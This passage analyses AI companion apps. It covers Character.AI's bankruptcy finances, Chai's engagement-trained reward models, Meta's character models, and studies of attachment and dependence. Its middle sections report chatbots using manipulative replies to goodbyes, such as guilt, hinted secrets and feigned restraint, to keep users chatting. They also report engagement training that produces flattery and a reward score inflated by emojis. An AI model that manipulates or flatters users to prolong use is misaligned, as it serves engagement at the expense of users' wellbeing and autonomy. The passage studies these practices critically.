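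These numbers don't measure what people would otherwise have done with the time. Apptopia tried to find out by tracking Netflix subscribers who downloaded Character.AI. Their Netflix viewing fell from about 50 minutes a day before the download to about 30 two months later. Some of them may have been tiring of Netflix anyway, and Apptopia reports no comparison group. Few people would call it a loss if the chatbot replaced those 20 minutes of television. But for anyone near Apptopia's average use of almost two and a half hours a day, at least two more hours must have come from somewhere else, such as other apps, homework, friends or sleep.

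### What payment adds

Payment seems to be better evidence than minutes of use that people value a chatbot, because spending ten dollars takes a more deliberate decision than starting a conversation. It also filters out people who are only curious. A subscriber who renews after several months knows the product and, unless they forgot that the subscription renews automatically, has judged it worth the price.

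Few of Character.AI's users paid for a subscription. Subscriptions brought in at most $2.8 million a month, and in some months less than $1 million, according to court figures reported by the American outlet 404 Media and repeated in Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026). At American prices, $2.8 million is the income from about 280,000 monthly subscribers, or 350,000 on the cheaper annual plan, which is between 2% and 3% of 12 million users. Lower prices abroad or deductions for app-store fees would raise the share somewhat.

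People who spent two hours a day with a chatbot but would not pay $9.99 a month for it may still have valued it highly. Chatting was free, so not subscribing shows at most that they didn't value the paid extras. Some may have wanted the extras but been unable to buy them, since many users were teenagers without a bank card or lived in countries where $9.99 is a lot of money.

Revenue per user varies a good deal between the three companies.

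| Product | Users | Revenue at an annual rate | Revenue per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (August 2026) | 12 million | $64 million | $0.44 |
| Replika (about 2024) | 2 million | $24–30 million | $1.00–1.25 |
| Chai (February 2026) | 4 million | $70 million | $1.46 |

The dates differ, the Replika figures are an outside estimate, and the count for Chai may not be monthly. Even if the figures were comparable, they would not show that Chai does its users three times as much good as Character.AI. A company can raise this number by improving its product, by charging for things that used to be free, or by losing users who never paid.

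Character.AI's monthly revenue per user more than tripled between mid-2025 and August 2026, from roughly 12 cents to 44 cents. The earlier figure is based on PYMNTS's figure of about $30 million in annual revenue and the company's claim of 20 million monthly users. In between, the company introduced advertisements, in-app purchases and usage limits, which angered many users. Subscriptions never exceeded $2.8 million a month, so at least $2.5 million of August's $5.3 million came from other sources. Advertisers pay for users' attention whether or not users are glad they gave it.

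Payment doesn't show whether a user is dependent either. A smoker who has tried to quit pays the same price for cigarettes as one who has never wanted to. Payment also doesn't show continued use, since a user who buys an annual subscription in January and deletes the app in February remains a paying customer until the following January.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In its court application, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The accounts don't support either a critic's view that the market rejected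 a harmful product or an admirer's view that lawyers ruined a service that millions of people loved.

Computing was the largest expense, averaging $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million in 2025 before falling to about $7 million in 2026, according to Spider's Web. The company had simplified its models, moved some work to cheaper infrastructure and begun adapting openly available models instead of developing its own. Pay and benefits added about $2.5 million a month, bringing the two costs to about $9.5 million. The company's highest monthly revenue was $5.3 million, so it would have lost more than $4 million a month even without any lawsuits.

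Legal costs made this worse, though it is harder to say by how much. The company lost $8 million to $9 million in August on revenue of $5.3 million, which implies that it spent around $14 million. Subtracting computing and pay at their average rates leaves $4 million to $5 million for lawyers, app-store fees, marketing and everything else. Legal trouble can also scare off investors, and the ban on open-ended chat for minors presumably lost the company some of its keenest users. By late summer, management feared that too many employees were leaving for the company to survive. According to CNA, the company's lawyer told the court that staff had been excited about the product and its users but had "lost faith in the company's trajectory".

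The third part of the explanation is willingness to pay. Costs of $14 million a month, spread over 12 million users, come to about $1.17 per user. Chai seems to earn more than that per user, which suggests that people will pay that much for this kind of product. Character.AI offered only a free version with advertisements and a $9.99 subscription, and nearly all of its users chose the free version. Nobody knows how many would have paid a dollar or two to keep their characters. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) draws a broad lesson about the industry, but the figures also fit a narrower one, that this company earned too little per user to cover its costs.

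Neither lesson shows whether users were better off. A company fails when it spends more money than it receives, whether or not it benefits its users. Its legal costs don't show that it served users badly, because it has to pay its lawyers even if the allegations are false. The company's defenders can't rely on the size of its audience when it failed either, because whether a large audience shows benefit is the question at issue.

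### The sale

*An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's statement on its bankruptcy filing, warned that the company would wind the platform down if no buyer came forward. Every user would then have counted as churn on the same day, whether happy or miserable.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November 2026, and Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder the next day, with an offer of $10 million in cash, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026). Its financial backer, an affiliate of the investment firm Octave, was not named until a court filing later that month. The judge then said he would approve Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, Russ (2026) reports in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*. The company won the auction with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, or more than $32 million including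 other consideration. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology.

The cash offer for Character.AI's app was about $2 for each of its 12 million monthly users. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* (2026) reports that Disney planned to pay 66 of the company's employees $60 million a year. That is more than twice the cash offer for the app. Both amounts reflect what the buyers expected to earn.

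The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia object to the sale. They argue that Character.AI promised users it would not sell their information, and that the contract sets no meaningful limits on what a new owner may do with millions of private conversations. The court appointed an independent ombudsman at their urging to review what happens to users' data, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company replies that the buyer is not a data broker, and that chat histories have to move with the platform so that users can keep their characters. It says that accounts of users under 18 will not transfer.

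As of 5 December 2026, the judge had not approved either sale. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, but on 3 December the states and the ombudsman asked for a seven-day delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). The company expected to complete both sales around the end of the month. A second bidder, Immersive Holdings, is prepared to buy the platform if the first purchase fails (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

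If the sale goes ahead, adult users will keep their characters and conversations under an owner that did not exist two months earlier. Anyone who opens the app the next morning will count as a retained user, whether they read about the sale and decided to stay or only tapped on a notification.

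## How companion apps are built to bring users back

The argument's second premise is that people return for what the product gives them, not because its maker has made leaving hard. Either cause raises retention. A company can make conversations more rewarding by giving its characters better memories and better jokes. It can also make time away from the app less comfortable, for instance by having a character plead with anyone who tries to log off.

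A little arithmetic shows why a company can't tell the two apart by counting visits. Let V be what a visit is worth to the user and W what the same time is worth elsewhere. Let C be the discomfort of staying away, such as guilt about a character that claims to be lonely. The user opens the app whenever

V > W − C

If a conversation is worth 4 to the user (V), an evening elsewhere is worth 5 (W), and staying away causes no guilt (C = 0), the user goes elsewhere and gets 5. If the company improves the conversation until V is 6, the user returns and gains 1. If the company instead raises C to 2, an evening elsewhere is worth only 3, so the user returns for a conversation worth 4. Returning is now the sensible choice, but the user is 1 worse off than before the company added the guilt. This user foresees everything and has full self-control, so the harm doesn't depend on the impulsive self in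 Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

Most companies keep their methods for raising retention to themselves. Chai Research has published a good deal about its own, beginning in 2023.

### Chai's reward model

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that chatbots had become fluent but companies still struggled to keep users. The usual remedy was to pay people to rank tens of thousands of replies, which is slow and expensive. Chai's team instead used its users' existing behavior as data.

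The researchers began with GPT-J, an openly available language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland. They then labelled replies from past chats, giving a reply a 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it and a 0 otherwise. With K set to 1, only the last reply in a conversation gets a 0. Setting K to 2, which gives the last two replies a 0, worked better. The full dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply.

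A second and much smaller language model, the reward model, then learned to predict the labels. For any reply it gives a score:

Score = probability that the user keeps talking, given the conversation so far and this reply

The chatbot drafted four replies to each user message, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. The chatbot itself stayed the same. Choosing among sixteen drafts made conversations about 14% longer than choosing among four, but it took more computing and risked slower replies. When the team delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

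If a user tells Marta, the chatbot character who is a retired ship's captain, that they are exhausted and ought to sleep, one draft reply might wish them good night and another might begin a story about a storm off Cape Horn. People tend to stop replying after a good night, so replies like the first will often have been labelled zero, and the app will probably send the story. The labelling rule counts any reply that ends a conversation as a failure, even when the user left because they had got what they came for, so Marta can end up keeping people awake without anyone at the company deciding that she should.

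The team also tried a label based on users' displeasure. Chai has a button that replaces a reply with a new one, so a reply got a 0 if the user pressed the button and a 1 if they didn't. To compare the labels, the team followed groups of new users for thirty days, with one group for each reward model and one with no reward model. Each group in Chai's retention tests had at least 10,000 people.

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in Day-30 retention |
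|---|---|---|
| keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If, say, 10% of new users were still there on day 30 without a reward model, a 30% gain would raise that to 13%, or 300 more people in a group of 10,000. According to the paper's abstract, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, which "translates to" a gain in retention of more than 30%. But those two figures don't describe the same chatbot. The model with the 30% gain lengthened conversations by only 17%, and the largest increase in the results section is 54%.

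The results in the table support defenders of these apps. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on whether people came back a month later. The one that avoided unwelcome replies raised retention twice as much and hardly lengthened conversations. If retention came mainly from trapping people in long sessions, one would expect the opposite. People seem to have returned because fewer replies annoyed them, which is a rise in V. The experiment also compared similar groups under different software, so the difference can't come from light users leaving.

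The study by Irvine and colleagues offers the defender little further support, because they measured only what people did in the app and how they rated its replies. They didn't ask whether anyone felt less lonely, slept worse or saw more of their friends. A user who found the replies less annoying and stayed up chatting until two in the morning would count as a success on every measure in the table.

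One of the measures also left out the heaviest users. On 25 October 2022, Chai recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1%, or roughly 500 conversations, had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations can shift the average sharply, so the team calculated average length only from conversations of up to 100 messages. That is a sensible way to get a stable number, but it excludes the conversations that anyone worried about dependence would want to examine first.

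### From choosing replies to changing the model

In the 2023 experiments, the reward model only picked among replies the chatbot would have written anyway. According to a timeline on Chai's website, the company went further in May 2023 by using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring replies become more likely, to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". A month later it enlarged the reward model, training it on 100 million signals from users. In November 2025 it began research on larger models to increase revenue and "screentime", and the following month it reported that both had risen by 25%.

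In *Blending Is All You Need*, Chai's researchers (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that picked one of three fairly small models at random to write each reply. Each model could see what the others had written, so the conversation took on something of all three. In a thirty-day test, new users who got the blend came back more often than those who got GPT-3.5, a far larger OpenAI model. The researchers concede that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest", so they also measure the average time each user spends, on the grounds that good conversations keep people for longer. But time spent has the same weakness. They also take the higher retention as showing that users found the blend more "useful", although users were never asked.

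Meta works in a similar way on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal is to increase engagement. Meta gave each new version to a random group of users for a week and compared them with a group who kept the old one. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did better than the version they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all.

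Almost anyone would welcome some of the changes. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, so a user who asked for a grumpy pirate was more likely to get one. In samples of users' conversations, the share of needless refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. Other changes are harder to judge. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy replies became rarer. This could mean that the characters were kinder, or that they were less willing to tell users something unwelcome. Nie and colleagues report engagement, safety and obedience to instructions, but not whether users were better off, and a week is too short to find out.

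On samples of users' conversations, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to the old version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high score. But when actual users tried version 12, the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Training had raised the score in ways people didn't care for, including a burst of emojis. The team noticed because it could check the score against engagement, its actual goal, and it now treats a score above 65% as a warning. If a company's engagement figures stopped tracking its users' welfare, it would get no such warning unless it also measured welfare.

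### What a companion replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, as they would to a person. The app can then reply before they leave, and Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied how apps respond to these goodbyes.

The researchers first audited six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four rounds of small talk with a companion, and then sent a prewritten goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people independently judged each one. The study counted a reply as manipulative if it used any of six tactics. The most common was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The others were claiming that the companion would suffer, pressing for an answer to a question, hinting at something still to come, pretending to hold the user back, and carrying on as if nobody had said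 goodbye.

The share of goodbyes met with manipulation was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellness, produced no manipulative replies. The overall figure of 37% is the average for the five apps that used manipulation, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Neither average measures how often real users encounter manipulation when they say goodbye, because the audit gave every app equal weight and used scripted small talk with new companions.

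Chai's low share is surprising because Chai had openly trained its models to keep sessions from ending. The researchers used an automated connection to Chai rather than the app's own screens, which may have affected the result. A model trained to keep people talking may also do so mainly earlier in the conversation, without any particular tactic for goodbyes. Either way, the training target alone doesn't predict how an app will respond when a user tries to leave. Nor does a clingy goodbye show that somebody planned it, since a language model trained on novels could have learned it from the many scenes in which one character begs another to stay.

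The team ran three experiments, with over 3,300 American adults in total, to test whether the tactics work. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie, then said goodbye. Jessie gave either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. They did not know that they would be paid for the extra time. In a later experiment, different people read a similar exchange, imagined that they used the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

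| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acting out physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint at getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise at leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Distress at being left | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The hint that Jessie had one more thing to say had the largest effect, and it is the source of the widely repeated finding that manipulative goodbyes raise engagement by up to 14 times. That figure refers to messages sent, and it is so large partly because people who got a polite goodbye sent almost none. The hint added about 80 seconds to the conversation. An extra 80 seconds a night is a small delay for one user, but it adds up for a company with millions of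 users.

Participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained Jessie's reply had made them feel. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, as people told the chatbot off, but it didn't make them stay longer. Enjoyment explained none of these effects. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made people far more curious, but they expected to enjoy further conversation equally with or without it, at around 57 on a 100-point scale. The hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

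The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in more than two fifths they were polite. Some offered to come back later or told the chatbot to take care of itself. The participants were still sending messages, so Chai's labelling rule would have given each manipulative reply a 1.

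The cruder tactics seem to drive users away. Pretending to restrain the user and showing distress both raised the intent to quit by more than 20 points. The hint, which kept people chatting longest, did not measurably raise it. A company that dropped whatever drove users away would therefore remove the pleading but keep the hint. Noticing the trick gives users some protection. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announces a talk by De Freitas, people who perceive an intent to manipulate become less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

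The experiments didn't follow participants into the next day, so they don't show that such goodbyes raise retention. They also measured intent to quit an imaginary app, not whether people quit a real one. They do show that a single sentence can make people use a chatbot more without making them like it more, a possibility that premise 2 has to rule out.

### Limits, check-ins and paid romance

Evidence about other features is thin. Irvine and colleagues mention in passing that Chai limited users who hadn't paid to 70 messages a day. Enough people used all 70 in one conversation to produce a visible spike in conversation lengths at that number. Users who are cut off in the middle of a scene have a reason to pay, and a reason to return the next day when the allowance resets. But the limit also gets people off the app, which some may appreciate. Chai gives no figures for the limit's effect on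 retention.

Replika's unprompted check-ins and its paid "Romantic Partner" setting could each serve a want that users already have or give them a new reason to stay. A check-in might remind a lonely person that the app is there when they need it, or it might create the wish that it then satisfies. Users pay to make the relationship romantic, so someone who stops paying may lose a partner as well as a set of features, a loss that few other subscriptions involve. Only an experiment or a decent survey of former subscribers could show how many people stay to avoid that loss and how many simply like the romance.

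### Flattery and the thumbs-up

One possible remedy is to ask users whether they liked the conversation and train on their answers. Meta's engineers tried a version of this, using models that predicted when a user would give a reply a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found that people tend to give the thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the models learned to favour flattery. OpenAI had already run into the same problem with ChatGPT. Researchers call it sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear. Nie and colleagues decided that such signals were unsafe to train on directly and used them only to help choose training examples.

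Ratings mislead for much the same reason as retention. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister might ask her companion chatbot who was right. If it takes her side, she feels better and taps the thumbs-up. If it suggests phoning her sister, she may tap nothing or close the app, annoyed. Which answer is better depends on how the sisters are getting on a month later, when nobody is asking her to rate the reply. If they have stopped speaking, she also has more reason to open the app in the evenings. The flattering answer then scores higher on both ratings and retention, and a company that compared the two could be wrongly reassured because they agree.

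Agreement between two measures is useful evidence only if they are likely to be wrong in different ways. Ratings and retention both measure how people respond to the product while they use it, so they are likely to share errors. Ratings also miss people who have already stopped using it.

Chai's user ratings are so high that they are of limited use. The app asked users to rate about one reply in twenty, and Irvine and colleagues report that 84% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum, while under 2% were one star. When the team trained a reward model to predict four-star replies, conversations grew by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Models designed to avoid the lowest ratings increased conversation length by 9% to 10%, and a model that predicted whether the user would go on talking increased it by roughly 50%. Users may give four stars out of politeness, or the replies they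 rate highly may differ from the ones that keep them typing. If they do differ, a company that wants longer conversations has a reason to disregard the ratings.

Satisfaction is still some evidence of benefit. Someone who says that a conversation was dreadful is probably right, and Chai's success with the replacement button suggests that complaints are more informative than praise. For a hedonist, pleasure during the conversation is part of the benefit, but the rest comes after the user has rated it.

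### The defence from fiction

Companies have a good reply to much of this. A shorter conversation is better for a task such as booking a flight, but a companion is more like a novel or a game, where the point is to be absorbed. Few people would accuse a thriller writer of manipulation for ending a chapter on a cliffhanger. In a press release, CHAI describes its users as people who chat with AI to "write interactive novels". On this view, a company that trains its chatbot to hold attention is only learning to write well. CHAI goes further on its *Applied Research* page and says that measures such as engagement increase "only by making the AI better".

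The defence explains some of the audit's results. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers talked to popular characters picked from the screen. A user who chooses a jealous vampire may want him to seize their arm at the door, and they haven't been tricked when he does. Replika is harder to excuse in this way because it presents its companion as a friend for everyday life rather than as a character in a story. Even so, 31% of its goodbyes used one of the tactics.

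The experiment with Jessie is a counterexample to the claim that engagement rises only when the AI gets better. The hint made people stay six times as long, but they looked forward to the conversation no more than anyone else did. If Chai replied that "better" just means better at engaging people, the claim would be true by definition and would no longer support the idea that users benefit.

The comparison with novels also overlooks that a companion responds when the user leaves. Its hint of a secret comes just after the user has said they are leaving, and there may be no secret, since the model makes up whatever comes next. A cliffhanger is written before anyone picks up the book, is the same for every reader, and belongs to a story that will end. Games are a closer match because many have no ending and adjust to the player. But critics raise the same complaint about games that use such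 tricks, so the comparison hardly settles the matter.

If companion apps are entertainment, it is fair to judge them by whether people enjoy them and are glad afterwards of the time they spent. That is a much lower standard than curing loneliness, and a great many users would probably say their app meets it. A company could find out by asking current and former users. But calling an app entertainment doesn't justify claims that it helps people with their lives, which is how Replika advertises itself.

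In the experiments, appeals to guilt did not keep people talking. The researchers had doubted that they would, because guilt usually depends on a relationship and participants had known the chatbot, Jessie, for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion for three years may respond quite differently to a plea to stay.

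## Attachment, habit and dependence

People keep returning to a companion chatbot for different reasons. Some love it, some open it out of habit, and some have decided to stop but can't. The argument's third premise is that what people repeatedly do is what they want on reflection. That fits people who love their companion, but it is doubtful for those who open it out of habit and false for those who are trying to stop.

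Ruth, the housebound user whose friends now visit, is attached to her companion. She looks forward to the conversations and would be sad to lose them, but they don't interfere with her mornings or her friendships. Owen is dependent, because he finds his use hard to control and loses sleep he needs because of it. He may or may not be fond of the character. A third user, Tom, has a habit. He opens the app every night as he plugs in his phone, answers the companion's question about his day in a line or two, and thinks no more about it.

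Suppose an app gains three cohorts of 1,000 users, and 700 people in each cohort lose interest within a month. The 300 who remain are all like Ruth in the first cohort, all like Tom in the second and all like Owen in the third. Ruth, Tom and Owen each open the app on 78 days out of 90. Ruth skips days when a friend is staying, Tom when he falls asleep on the sofa, and Owen when he has deleted the app. On a typical day after the first month, 300 × 78/90 = 260 people from each cohort open the app. Day-60 and Day-90 retention are therefore 26% in all three cohorts, and their retention curves match.

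To tell the cohorts apart, the company would have to change something or ask a question.

| | Ruth | Tom | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for returning | Attachment | Habit | Dependence |
| If the app's icon moved to a hidden folder | Opens it anyway | Often forgets | Opens it anyway |
| If the phone offered a nightly time limit | Declines | Sees no need | Accepts |
| If the app closed for good | Grieves | Misses it for a day or two | Is distressed, and perhaps relieved |

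Real people are less tidy. Someone can love a companion, open it by reflex and still wish they used it less.

### Attachment to a chatbot

De Freitas argues that companion users show all four markers by which psychologists recognise attachment: they stay close to the companion, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to get on with the rest of their lives. He concedes that the evidence for the last marker is the most tentative. Closeness is easier to document. In one study he describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship.

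Attachment to an AI does not always displace other people. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports interviews with 13 people in relationships with an AI, none of whom had set out to find a romantic partner. Five also had a human partner, and four of them had told that partner about the AI. One participant said the AI filled a different role from a husband or wife. The relationships had lasted between 4 and 28 months, so the sample leaves out anyone who tried an AI romance and gave up in the first weeks. The study does not measure how often attachment to an AI leaves other relationships in place.

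The young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) had dated AI companions. They valued a partner who was always available, took little effort and didn't make them feel guilty about burdening anyone. Many were ashamed of the relationship because they expected other people to look down on it. One participant chatted from waking up until falling asleep. That much conversation very likely displaced something, but whether it displaced anything the participant valued depends on how they would otherwise have spent the day.

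De Freitas predicts that a companion's pleas to stay will work better on attached users than they did on people who had just met Jessie, the chatbot in his experiments. An attached user who left would lose a source of comfort and also abandon someone who seems to need them. He suspects that older people who have lost family or pets are especially vulnerable, because they have fewer others to look after.

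### Habit

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) illustrates habit with an anecdote from the psychologist Guthrie. He was telling a visitor that eating an apple is a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had finished the apple and lit a cigarette without noticing. A habit in this sense is an action that a situation triggers when a person's attention is elsewhere, and it requires neither pleasure nor craving.

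Tom's nightly check-in shows that he once found the app worth opening, but it is weak evidence of whether he still does or would rather stop. The answer matters little in his case because the visit takes a minute.

Economists use the word "habit" more broadly, for any case where using something now makes a person use more of it later. Ruth's bond would count, because every conversation gives her and the companion more to talk about next time. Such a habit can be harmless or good, as when practice makes playing the piano more enjoyable. It causes trouble when it increases use that the person didn't want in the first place.

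### Wanting and liking

Robinson and Berridge have argued for more than thirty years that the brain handles wanting something separately from enjoying it, so people may keep going back for something they don't enjoy. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the chemical messenger dopamine in the relevant brain regions still liked sugar, and licked their lips when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. But they had no drive to get it, and never ate or drank of their own accord. This contradicted the view, held by most neuroscientists in the 1980s, that dopamine produced pleasure.

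People can also seek out something they say is worthless. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of the drug or another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more often, even though they said both buttons were worthless and insisted that they were trying them equally.

Robinson and Berridge use "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean a pull toward a reward that cues such as a place or a familiar object can trigger. Liking is the pleasure of having the reward. According to their theory, repeated drug use can make vulnerable people's dopamine systems overreact to the drug's cues for months or years, so that "wanting" grows while liking stays flat or falls. The pull depends heavily on context. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over and they will soon be able to smoke.

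An addicted person can feel an intense urge and still sincerely wish to quit, so such "wanting" differs from what premise 3 means by what people want on reflection. If Owen's trouble is of this kind, being in bed at half past eleven may trigger an urge to open the app, however dull last night's conversation was. Habit alone would not explain his behaviour, because he deliberately finds the app in the store, installs it and logs in again. Robinson and Berridge make a similar point about people with addictions, who find ingenious new ways to get a drug, which they could not do by automatic routine.

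Incentive-sensitization theory was developed to explain drug addiction, though, and chatbots don't involve a drug. Even with heroin, only 25–40% of people who try it become addicted. *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016) notes that psychologists have begun to apply the distinction between liking and wanting to behaviour such as gambling. Whether conversation can have the same effect needs to be tested in experiments on conversation.

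### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

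The researchers controlled how much the chatbot acted like a friend by using a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a language model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. Adding the vector made the model warm, humorous and ready to describe feelings and experiences as its own. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five strengths, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

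After every conversation, participants rated on 100-point scales how engaging and likeable the AI was. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell slightly, by about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose.

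Once a week, participants also rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues treat as their measure of wanting. This sadness was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI, and it rose over the month for everyone, faster for those with the warmer versions. People who had talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot also became about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. On average, then, wanting and enjoyment diverged modestly.

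Kirk and colleagues found that participants felt less understood each week, especially by the warmer versions of the chatbot. They use this finding to distinguish participants' fading excitement and deepening attachment from the same pattern in a good marriage, where people should feel better understood over time.

The researchers then sorted individuals by whether their liking and their wanting rose or fell over the month.

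| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less as a sign of "dependency formation", which is too strong a description of the raw figure. Liking fell for 41% of participants and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two were unrelated, 28% would show both changes by chance. Fewer did, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together. The classification also ignores the size of each change, so a tiny drop in liking counts as much as a large one.

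The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Compared with relationship-avoiding AI, relationship-seeking AI led one additional person in every 23 (about 4 percentage points) to miss the chatbot more while enjoying it less. The increase was one in every 11 (about 9 points) when relationship-seeking AI that discussed personal matters, the combination closest to a companion app, was compared with relationship-avoiding AI that discussed policy. A company that makes its chatbot friendlier should therefore expect some more users to develop this pattern.

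The experiment is weaker evidence of dependence than its vocabulary suggests. It measured wanting with a single question about sadness, which is closer to the separation distress of attachment than to the cocaine users' drive to press a button. Much of the rise in wanting came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. They were paid £12 an hour and followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment could not show whether they would overuse the chatbot or fail to stay away from it.

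Still, one measure recorded behavior rather than self-reports. At the end, participants could leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI before the researchers shut it down. About 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were about twice those in a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. Participants' well-being showed no matching gain over the month. The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, and people who discussed personal matters ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

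### How economists measure unwanted use

Owen's deletions suggest that he uses the app more than he would choose in advance. Economists call this a self-control problem. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song devised a way to measure it for social media in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

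To measure habit formation, the economists offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Cutting back also made it easier to keep use down after the payments ended. The group used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

To measure self-control problems, the study gave another random group a tool for setting daily time limits that took effect the next day. Nobody was paid to use it, and someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to. Yet 78% set limits that constrained them and kept them to the end, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool.

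The 22 minutes understate the problem because unwanted use also strengthens the habit, which increases later use. With that effect included, self-control problems account for an average of 48 minutes a day in the economists' model, or 31% of all use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, report that the figure is under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

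If these estimates are right, premise 3 holds for about two thirds of the time people spend on social media and fails for the rest. Defenders of the apps can take some comfort from that, and the economists stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still gain a great deal from it. They put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users start at $50 billion.

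The 31% figure for social media doesn't justify concluding that 37 of Character.AI's 120 minutes a day are unwanted. The participants were adults with an average age of 34 who had answered an advertisement in 2020, early in the pandemic, and the researchers had guided them through setting their limits. A companion could be easier to leave than social media, where people stay partly because their friends are there. But limiting time with a companion can feel like rejecting someone, which limiting time on Instagram doesn't, and a user who feels responsible for a companion might refuse a limit that they badly need. People who spend less time on Instagram may also spend more of it with friends, whom some companion users don't have.

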